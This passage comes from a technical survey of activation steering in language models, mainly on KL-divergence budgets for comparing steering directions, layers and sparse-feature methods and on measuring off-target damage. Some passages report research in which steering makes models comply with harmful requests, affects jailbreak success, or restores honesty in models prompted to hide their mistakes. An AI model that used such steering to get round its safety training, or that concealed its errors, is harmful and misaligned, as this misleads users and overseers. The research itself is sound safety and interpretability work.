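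Each layer's budget was again the KL of its own mean difference at the fixed relative norm. For truthfulness in LLaMA, this budget ranged from 0.0004 nats at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. Under the quadratic law, a vector at layer 28 could have almost four times the effect of an equally efficient vector at layer 4.

This makes comparisons fair between directions within a layer, but not between layers. Sometimes the difference between layers is so large that unequal KL doesn't change which has the larger effect. The mean-difference direction had an effect of 0.333 on truthfulness at layer 14 but only 0.011 at layer 28, even though the KL at layer 28 was nearly five times as large. Equalizing KL would increase the ratio of the two effects from 30 to about 65.

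In other cases, comparing layers at equal KL could reverse their ranking. For sentiment in LLaMA, the effect was 0.849 at layer 14 and 1.135 at layer 28. Sadeghi and Becker don't give the sentiment budgets for each layer. If those budgets grew between the two layers as much as the truthfulness budgets did, the effect at layer 28 would be about 0.52 at layer 14's KL, and layer 28 would have looked better only because it received stronger steering.

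### Rotations that never reached the budget

An intervention may be unable to reach a given KL budget. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the hidden state towards each direction, with a gate that reduced the rotation when the state already pointed that way. With their settings, the gate prevented any rotation once the cosine between the state and the direction exceeded about 0.008. The largest rotation was 40 degrees, or 4 degrees in Gemma.

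For sentiment, no direction from $\tau$ to the mean difference reached the budget in LLaMA, and no direction at all reached it in Qwen. In LLaMA, the gate's average value for the mean difference was 0.00 on both neutral and task texts, so the intervention caused almost no rotation, and its low KL is not evidence that rotation steers without side effects. In the remaining four cases, the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

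The gate also makes equal KL misleading when both directions reach the budget. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the gate's average value for the intermediate direction at $10\tau$ was 0.21 on neutral text and 0.43 on the task. For the mean difference, it was 0.57 and 0.64. Calibrating on neutral text therefore let rotation increase on the task by a factor about 1.8 times as large for the intermediate direction as for the mean difference. The best intermediate direction had 73% more effect than the mean difference, and the gate could account for that whole advantage, though the factor of 1.8 may not apply exactly because the best direction was closer to $32\tau$.

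Any method that steers only some inputs has this problem, because it can steer very strongly on the task while using little of its KL budget if it rarely acts on neutral text. For another conditional method, which steers only questions flagged by a probe, Sadeghi and Becker matched the strength instead of the KL, because the KL would mostly have measured how often the probe flagged a Wikipedia sentence.

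### Eight sparse-feature methods at common budgets

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features out of thousands and rebuilds the state from them. Kaneko and colleagues introduce a variant called S2S, which trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. To steer, they add a vector to the feature activations at every layer and rebuild the hidden states from the result. They compare S2S with seven other sparse-feature methods on three GPT-2 models, three Pythia models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

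The same steering strength can have very different effects in two sets of features, so one study calibrated strength separately for each method, task, training run and direction of steering. The researchers tested strengths on a logarithmic grid, extended the grid until it covered all the KL budgets, and interpolated to find the strengths that gave 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token. They chose these budgets from the range every method could reach, before looking at test scores.

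They interpolate linearly in the logarithm of the strength. If this means treating KL as linear in log strength, the result is only approximate. For example, if a strength of 1 gives 0.02 nats and a strength of 2 gives 0.08, interpolation predicts 0.05 nats at a strength of 1.41, but the quadratic law gives 0.04. A finer grid reduces the error, and taking the logarithm of KL as well would remove it.

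At the main KL budget of 0.05 nats, S2S had the largest effect in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and it was significantly better than every other method in 12. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, where another method scored 0.158 and S2S scored 0.152. In GPT-2 Large, S2S changed a classifier's estimate of the probability of positive sentiment by 0.197 on average, compared with 0.178 for the runner-up. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 49.8 percentage points, compared with 43.2 for the runner-up. The ranking was the same at 0.01 and 0.10 nats.

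In the 15 settings that S2S won, it led the runner-up by about 8–17%. If the effect grows in proportion to strength, a method would need 16–36% more KL to gain that much. The calibration error in the example above is large enough to matter if it differs between methods, although using the same procedure for every method makes such a difference less likely. The ranking also stayed the same at two other budgets, which is reassuring because interpolation errors would probably vary between budgets.

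The gains on TruthfulQA are surprisingly large for a KL of 0.05 nats per token. By the small-push law, that KL corresponds to a typical change of about 0.32 in a token's log-probability. A ten-token answer could gain about 3 nats, possibly enough to change which answer ranks first, but only if the log-probabilities of all its tokens rose together. The steering vector comes from other TruthfulQA questions, so it may partly capture how that dataset words its correct answers.

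Kaneko and colleagues measure KL on text from the task, not on neutral text, so their budget limits the intended change and the side effects together. A method that does better under this budget produces more of the behaviour for a given change in the model's predictions on movie reviews or TruthfulQA answers. But it might change predictions on unrelated text more than other methods do, because the budget doesn't cover that text.

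### Steering from each method's own zero

Rebuilding a hidden state from sparse features isn't exact, so a sparse-feature method changes the model's predictions even at a strength of zero. Kaneko and colleagues keep this change out of the comparison by measuring both the KL and the improvement from each method's own output at zero:

$$D_m(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{m,0}\,\|\,p_{m,c})\big],$$

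where $p_{m,c}$ is method $m$'s prediction at strength $c$. This is the right baseline for asking which features steer most efficiently, because reconstruction error would otherwise use up part of the budget.

However, anyone who uses the method also gets the reconstruction error. In GPT-2 Large, rebuilding the hidden state at every layer without steering had these effects:

| Method | KL from the original model | Increase in perplexity | Change in accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test |
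|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.137 nats | 11.8% | −4.3 points |
| S2S trained to predict hidden states instead of features | 0.101 nats | 8.4% | −2.9 points |
| S2S | 0.083 nats | 6.8% | −2.2 points |

All three KLs exceed the main steering budget of 0.05. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared length, so if the reconstruction and steering changes are unrelated, their KLs roughly add. They would then total about 0.13 nats for S2S and 0.19 for the transcoder. Matching total KL instead would let S2S steer more strongly, increasing its lead over the transcoder.

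The result would be different against an ordinary steering vector, which causes no change at zero strength. S2S would exceed a total budget of 0.05 nats before any steering. Kaneko and colleagues' 16 comparisons include only sparse-feature methods, so they don't show whether S2S is better than adding a mean-difference vector.

Prompting, another alternative, has no vector whose strength could be calibrated. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares it with steering by plotting how strongly a concept appears in the text against a combined score for eleven side effects. In two Gemma-2 models, almost no steering setting both expressed the concept more strongly and had fewer side effects than prompting. When two methods are compared, plotting the whole range of strengths also shows whether their ranking changes with strength, which a comparison at one KL budget can't show.

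### Effects beyond the next token

Within one model, comparing directions or layers at equal KL removes an important confound, because one vector can no longer score better just by changing the measured predictions more. But Sadeghi and Becker measure KL only on the next token, whereas on TruthfulQA they steer every token of an answer and add up the effects.

Two vectors with the same next-token KL may affect a longer text differently, especially if they are added at different layers. A vector added after the last layer changes only the current prediction, whereas one added at a middle layer can also affect later tokens through attention.

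The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) changed the hidden state at one token and found that little of the change carried over to the same layer's state at the next step. It concludes that steering has to be repeated to have a lasting effect. But steering at a single token can be enough if it changes which token the model outputs. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to answer maths problems directly, and its most likely first token was a number or a dollar sign. Steering made "Let" the most likely first token, which often begins a step-by-step solution. In one version of the experiment, starting the steering one step later removed most of its effect.

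A longer horizon, such as SteerCheck's 16 tokens, can capture some of these effects. A fair comparison of layers would need such a horizon and the same KL budget at every layer.

### Does a nat mean the same thing in two models?

Using the same KL budget in every model is not necessarily fairer than giving each its own, because the same KL can correspond to different changes in output, partly due to differences in tokenizers. Suppose steering makes "ecstatic" equally more likely in two models. One has a single token for the word, while the other splits it into two, and the second token is nearly certain after the first. In the model that splits the word, almost all the KL falls on the first token, so the average per token over the word is about half as large.

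Reporting KL per byte of text would correct for the number of tokens. However, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this correction isn't neutral between tokenizers for log loss. They compared untrained models that give every token the same probability. On the same English text, the loss differed by 0.88 bits per byte between two tokenizers that each had 200,000 tokens.

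That bias doesn't carry over directly to steering, because every model has a KL of zero from itself. But the tokenizer still matters when the measurement covers only one prediction, as in Sadeghi and Becker's study. A distribution over whole words can reflect changes that don't appear in a distribution over their first few letters, so longer tokens can give a higher KL for the same change in the text.

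Models also differ in how strongly their logits respond to steering and in how confident they are. As in the boiling-soup example, a confident model's logits can move a lot without producing much KL divergence.

For example, suppose two models each assign probabilities to two options. On neutral text, the first model gives its top option 90% and the second gives its top option 99%. To reach a KL of 0.002 nats on that text, steering has to change the gap between the logits by about 0.21 in the first model and 0.64 in the second. If both models give each option 50% on the task, those same changes produce KLs of about 0.006 and 0.05 nats. The second model's KL on the task is about nine times the first's, even though the two were equal on neutral text.

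The choice of neutral text can create such differences. One model may have nearly memorized a Wikipedia passage that another predicts poorly. Sadeghi and Becker also gave their chat models plain text without the usual conversation formatting, and such input may be more unusual for some models than for others.

Equal KL can also hide differences in which tokens change. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) separates the possible answers to a question, $A$, from the remaining tokens, $R$:

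$$\mathrm{KL} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1-p_A)K_R .$$

$K_M$ measures the shift of probability between the answers and everything else, $K_A$ the changes among the answers, and $K_R$ the changes among the rest; $p_A$ is the unsteered probability of the answers. If $p_A$ is 10%, a KL of 0.05 nats could come entirely from a large change among the answers ($K_A = 0.5$) or entirely from a small one among the rest ($K_R = 0.056$). In a gender task, adjusting interventions to match on $K_R$ made them more alike outside the answers but less alike within them.

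This doesn't undermine the main results of the two studies, because both rank directions or methods within a model and then check whether the ranking holds in others. S2S can outperform the alternatives in both GPT-2 and Gemma even if 0.05 nats is a mild disturbance in one and a serious one in the other. It is a problem for comparing the effects themselves between models, for example to claim that Gemma is easier to steer than GPT-2.

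Comparing KL across models would require a reference point within each model. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured the KL caused by changes such as fine-tuning and storing weights at lower precision, and found that each type of change has a characteristic scale. Researchers could divide a steering vector's KL by the KL caused by storing the same model's weights in 8 bits, measured on the same text. Differences between models in tokenizer and confidence would then affect both numbers and partly cancel, although lower precision may also affect some models more than others.

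## Does low KL mean little off-target damage?

A low KL on a set of prompts means that steering hardly changed the model's next-token predictions on those prompts. Off-target damage is broader, since it includes wrong answers, lost skills and unsafe replies on any prompt a user might send. The two are related, as side effects on other behaviours often more than doubled when Siu and colleagues removed their KL cut-off. But KL can be misleading. On prompts that call for the target behaviour, it includes the change the experimenter wanted. It also rises when the model rewords an answer without changing its meaning. A low average can hide a few very large changes, and KL measured on neutral text can't reveal a failure that only certain other prompts trigger.

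### Training a model to keep KL low

*Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) provides good evidence that lowering KL protects usefulness. In it, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues steered Llama-2-chat-7B with a vector meant to make the model more cautious about harmful requests. A vector strong enough to improve safety also made ordinary answers worse, in some cases by about a point on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

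Their remedy, KL-then-steer, trains the model to be less affected by steering on ordinary prompts. Most training steps add a randomly chosen steering vector to the model at a random strength, then adjust the weights to reduce the reverse KL between the steered model and the original on general question-answering prompts. Some steps use no vector, so that the model also stays close to the original without steering.

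With the best method, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeded 44% less often than on the original model, while the MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%, or at most 0.15 points. The training also helped with a vector against sycophancy. At a given steering strength, the trained model chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often.

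This is better evidence than a correlation, because the training was designed to lower KL and the model stayed useful. It doesn't show how much MT-Bench scores change per nat of KL, though, since the training changed the model's weights as well as its response to steering. Low KL on benign prompts is also weaker evidence of safety in a model that was trained to produce it.

### Failures that neutral text doesn't trigger

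Stickland and colleagues trained a model to ignore steering, which should in principle weaken the vector's effect everywhere, but the effect stayed strong on jailbreak prompts. They attribute this to those prompts being unlike the questions used in training. They wanted a strong effect on jailbreak prompts, but a vector could equally have a strong harmful effect on unusual prompts, and its KL on ordinary questions would be just as low.

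For example, at a fixed KL on neutral prompts, some of SteerCheck's truthfulness vectors made models contradict users who were right. Another example is in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, where Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told the models to hide their mistakes, then tried to restore their honesty by steering.

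They compared three methods. One adds the same vector to every token. The other two leave a token alone if its hidden state is already far enough along the honesty direction. If it isn't, the "target" method moves it to a fixed point on the honest side of a threshold, and the "mirror" method reflects it across the threshold, or further at higher strengths. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The results for Llama were:

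| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to be honest | 93 | 95 | – |
| None, told to be dishonest | 24 | 94 | – |
| Same vector at every token | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

Without steering, Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The target method lowered that score by about 16 points, although Llama's answers to the honesty prompts remained coherent.

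Herbster and colleagues also used cross-entropy to measure how likely the steered answers were under the unsteered model with the honest prompt. Over text from the steered model, this equals the reverse KL from the honestly prompted model plus the steered model's own entropy. For the target method on Llama, cross-entropy was close to its minimum at the strength they chose, so it did not reveal the loss on MMLU. On Qwen, the target method's cross-entropy stayed near that of the dishonest answers even though the model kept its capabilities, so choosing between the two cases by cross-entropy would have meant picking the damaged model.

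The measurement used the wrong prompts to detect off-target damage. On Llama, tokens from neutral text such as MMLU questions often fell below the honesty threshold, so the target method steered inputs that needed no correction. Cross-entropy on the honesty prompts couldn't show the effect of this unnecessary steering, but KL on a sample of exam questions probably would have. Neutral text is still useful, but it should include the kinds of task the model has to keep doing well.

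### Separating the intended change from the rest

Successful steering has to produce some KL on target prompts. Park and colleagues separate this necessary KL from the rest by pairing words that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother" when steering from male to female. They treat words that don't express the concept, such as "friend", as neutral.

To get the off-target distribution, they add up the probabilities within each pair. "Father" and "mother" become a single entry for "parent", and "friend" keeps its own. Ideal steering moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves these totals unchanged. If the balance between the two concepts is the same in every pair, the forward KL splits exactly:

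$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = m\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{W}\|\,q^{W}) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{Z}\|\,q^{Z}).$$

Here $m$ is the total probability of the paired words in the unsteered model, $p^W$ and $q^W$ are the balances between the two concepts before and after steering, and $p^Z$ and $q^Z$ are the off-target distributions. The second term is the off-target KL.

Suppose the text is "This is my" and the model chooses among five words:

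| | father | mother | brother | sister | friend | Total KL | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36% | 4% | 27% | 3% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Clean switch | 4% | 36% | 3% | 27% | 30% | 1.23 | 0 |
| Leaky push | 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 65% | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The clean switch does exactly what the experimenter wants, with a total KL of 1.23 nats. The leaky push makes the paired words only half female and moves much of the probability to "friend". Its total KL is less than half that of the clean switch, although it causes all the off-target damage in the table.

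Park and colleagues found leaks of this kind in Gemma-3-4B. When they added a vector to turn base verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains", part of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to" during the shift. They measured the total probability of the paired words, the off-target KL, and how much the off-target entries changed rank. On all three measures, their own method, which reaches a given probe score with the least forward KL, did better than adding the vector directly.

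The measures didn't always agree. With some mean-difference vectors, plain addition kept the off-target KL low, but the ranking of the off-target entries could still change considerably. The rank measure is

$$\sum_z p^Z(z)\,\left|\frac{1}{\text{new rank of } z} - \frac{1}{\text{old rank of } z}\right| .$$

If the top two entries have probabilities of 40% and 38% and steering swaps them, the off-target KL is only 0.001 nats, but the rank measure is 0.39. The swap can change the output every time if the model always picks the most likely word, but it affects only about one word in fifty if the model samples in proportion to probability. The rank measure, however, misses changes in probability that preserve the order. If the top entry rises from 40% to 95% and the order stays the same, the rank measure is zero, while the KL can exceed 1 nat.

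The split requires a list of word pairs. Park and colleagues used a language model to help compile more than 300 pairs for changes in verb form and for translation from English to French. Honesty and sycophancy have no such list, because whether an answer is honest usually depends on the whole claim. For behaviours like these, experimenters have to measure KL on neutral prompts instead.

### Rewording and changes of meaning

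Even on neutral prompts, some KL is harmless. Suppose a model describes a house as "big" with probability 60% and "large" with probability 40%, and steering changes these to 20% and 80%. The forward KL is 0.38 nats, almost four times the limit of 0.1 that Siu and colleagues use, but readers would hardly notice. Now suppose the model is asked whether two medicines are safe together, and steering raises the probability of the wrong answer from 1% to 10%. If the only other answer is the correct one, the forward KL is just 0.07 nats.

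Grouping words by meaning before computing KL would fix the first problem. "Big" and "large" would form one group with a probability of 100% before and after steering, so the KL would be zero. Grouping can lower KL but never raise it. However, it is hard to decide which words belong together, and a whole answer has far too many possible wordings to group by hand.

Comparing complete answers is more practical. Herbster and colleagues compared embeddings of steered answers with embeddings of answers from the honestly prompted model. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For honesty, they matched individual sentences, since one false sentence can spoil an otherwise accurate answer. The similarity was highest at about the same layers where the language-model judge rated steering most effective. Rewording affects embedding similarity less than it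 affects KL, but the similarity can stay high even when a single "not" reverses a sentence's meaning.

The medicine example is a harder problem because KL does not reveal the damage at all. Weighting tokens by importance would require knowing which errors matter, and if we know that, it is simpler to check the answers.

### What an average can hide

As with the soup sentences, a low average KL can hide large changes on a few prompts. Reporting the maximum or a high percentile helps, but only if the sample includes one of those prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is badly affected, a random sample of 200, the number of sentences that Sadeghi and Becker use, has an 82% chance of missing them all. A larger sample would partly solve this, but searching for prompts that the vector affects strongly is probably more efficient.

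Averages are even less informative for selective methods, such as the target and mirror methods, because the tokens they leave alone lower the average.

Averaging over contexts also hides whether a vector has the same effect in each of them. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered single features from sparse autoencoders and measured how closely each logit shift lined up with the feature's average shift. A score of 1 means the shifts always lie along the same line. In held-out tests, average scores were about 0.80–0.88 in Pythia-70M but only about 0.17–0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In those two models, steering the same feature changed the predictions in quite different ways from one text to the next. KL measures how far the predictions move but not in which direction, so steering a feature with a low average KL could still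 have unrelated effects in different contexts.

Long conversations cause a similar problem. Herbster and colleagues had the steered Llama talk for ten turns with a simulated user in distress. They had instructed it to be dismissive in the system prompt, and the steering was meant to restore compassion. When they added the same vector at every token, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. With the mirror method, repetition stayed stable. Strong steering also lengthened single replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Their cross-entropy figures cover only the first 50 tokens of a reply, so they would not reflect most of these changes.

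Measuring KL over more tokens might not be enough to detect repetitive text. Once a text has started to repeat itself, the unsteered model also assigns a higher probability to further repetition. The two models' predictions may then be very similar, so the KL per token could fall as the text gets worse. Counting repeated phrases is a more direct test and takes little compute.

### Measuring damage inside the model

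Some researchers look for side effects in the model's activations instead of its predictions. Duan counts how many sparse-autoencoder features at a later layer move by more than 0.05, then divides the count by the length of the logit shift. The idea is that a precise intervention should change the output while disturbing few other features. Duan also reports KL divided by the same length, so the two measures can be compared.

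Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's vector at the final token of short Wikipedia passages. The best single predictor of the damage differed between models:

- In GPT-2 Small, it was crowding, meaning how closely a feature's vector resembles its nearest neighbours. Its rank correlation with the number of features moved was 0.47.
- In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of that number was the size of the logit shift that the vector would cause if it went straight to the output layer. The correlations were 0.39 and 0.46.
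- In Gemma, the strongest predictor was the length of the vector that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. It predicted how consistent the effect was across contexts, with a correlation of 0.35, and not how many features moved.

The first two results partly reflect steering strength, since a stronger vector usually changes more features. Dividing by the logit shift reduces this problem.

Duan then used combinations of predictors to choose "clean" and "messy" features and tested them on new text. The table shows whether each measure distinguished the two groups. A small p-value means that a difference as large as the observed one would be unlikely by chance:

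| Model | Features moved per unit of effect, clean and messy | p-value | p-value for KL per unit of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.49 and 4.01 | 0.020 | 0.000001 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.68 and 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.00003 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.43 and 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger autoencoder | 0.25 and 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The two measures agree in GPT-2 and disagree in Pythia and Gemma, in opposite directions. This is only moderate evidence against either one, because the groups had just 25 to 32 features each and a large p-value doesn't show that two groups are equal. The difference in Gemma was also only about 4%. But someone choosing features by KL alone could easily have chosen differently from someone counting moved features.

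Neither measure tests harm directly. A feature can move without affecting any answer. Dividing KL by the logit shift also doesn't fully correct for strength. Under the quadratic law, doubling the strength quadruples the KL and doubles the logit shift, so KL per unit of effect doubles. Dividing by the square of the shift would remove this dependence. The feature count has a similar problem because it uses a fixed threshold. When Duan doubled the strength from 0.5 to 1 in GPT-2, the clean group moved more than twice as many features per unit of effect. At a strength of 2, the clean group no longer had a clear advantage.

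Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use a cost based on how the model normally uses its hidden state. For a steered state $x$ and an original state $h$, both scaled to length one, the cost is

$$(x-h)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-h),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. Moving the state along a direction that ordinary text uses heavily costs more than moving it along one that ordinary text rarely uses. The formula has the same shape as the small-push law for KL, with $\Sigma$ in place of the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix describes how much a direction affects the next-token prediction, whereas $\Sigma$ describes how much the hidden state normally occupies that direction.

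In Qwen2.5-14B, this cost had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, including maths, general knowledge and common sense. But the data points come from two steering methods, each applied at different strengths. Stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so KL, or even the length of the added vector, might correlate just as well. A better test would fix the strength, vary the direction, and see which measure best predicts the drop in accuracy.

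Nguyen and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, using a method they built to minimise the cost. They steered four models to comply with harmful requests. At the same success rate, models steered with this method were up to 20% more accurate on the benchmarks than models steered by simply adding a vector. However, the method did about as well as an ordinary rotation towards the same direction, which treats all other directions alike. Averaged over strengths, the two differed by between −0.25 and +0.33 percentage points in accuracy and between −0.7 and +2.1 points in success rate.

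Most of the gain over adding a vector therefore probably comes from keeping the hidden state's length fixed, which both methods do. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that imperfect optimisation explains the cases where rotation did slightly better. Another possibility is that activation cost predicts damage from stronger steering well but helps little in choosing between directions. The same may be true of KL. Measuring KL, activation cost and benchmark accuracy for many directions at matched strengths would resolve both questions.

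### What to report alongside KL

No single measure covers all these failures, but most of the checks are inexpensive compared with building and tuning a steering vector:

| Check | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Off-target KL, where word pairs exist | Intended change that looks like damage, or a leak to unrelated words |
| How often the most likely token changes | A small KL that still changes the output |
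| Comparison of whole answers by people, a language model or embeddings | A high KL that is only rewording; human or model judges can also catch a low KL that hides a change of meaning |
| Maximum and 99th percentile of KL over prompts | A few large changes behind a low average |
| Repetition and length over long answers and several turns | Text that gets worse after the measured tokens |
| Accuracy on general benchmarks such as MMLU, and grades on MT-Bench | Lost knowledge or usefulness |
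| Prompts close to the target that shouldn't change, such as users who are right | A vector that is too broad, for example one that makes the model disagree with everyone |
| Jailbreaks and other safety tests | Harm that ordinary text doesn't trigger |

The last three matter most when the KL on neutral text is low, because they use prompts that the calibration did not cover. They should use the exact strength that the KL budget produced, and compare the results with those from the unsteered model and from steering with a random vector at the same KL.
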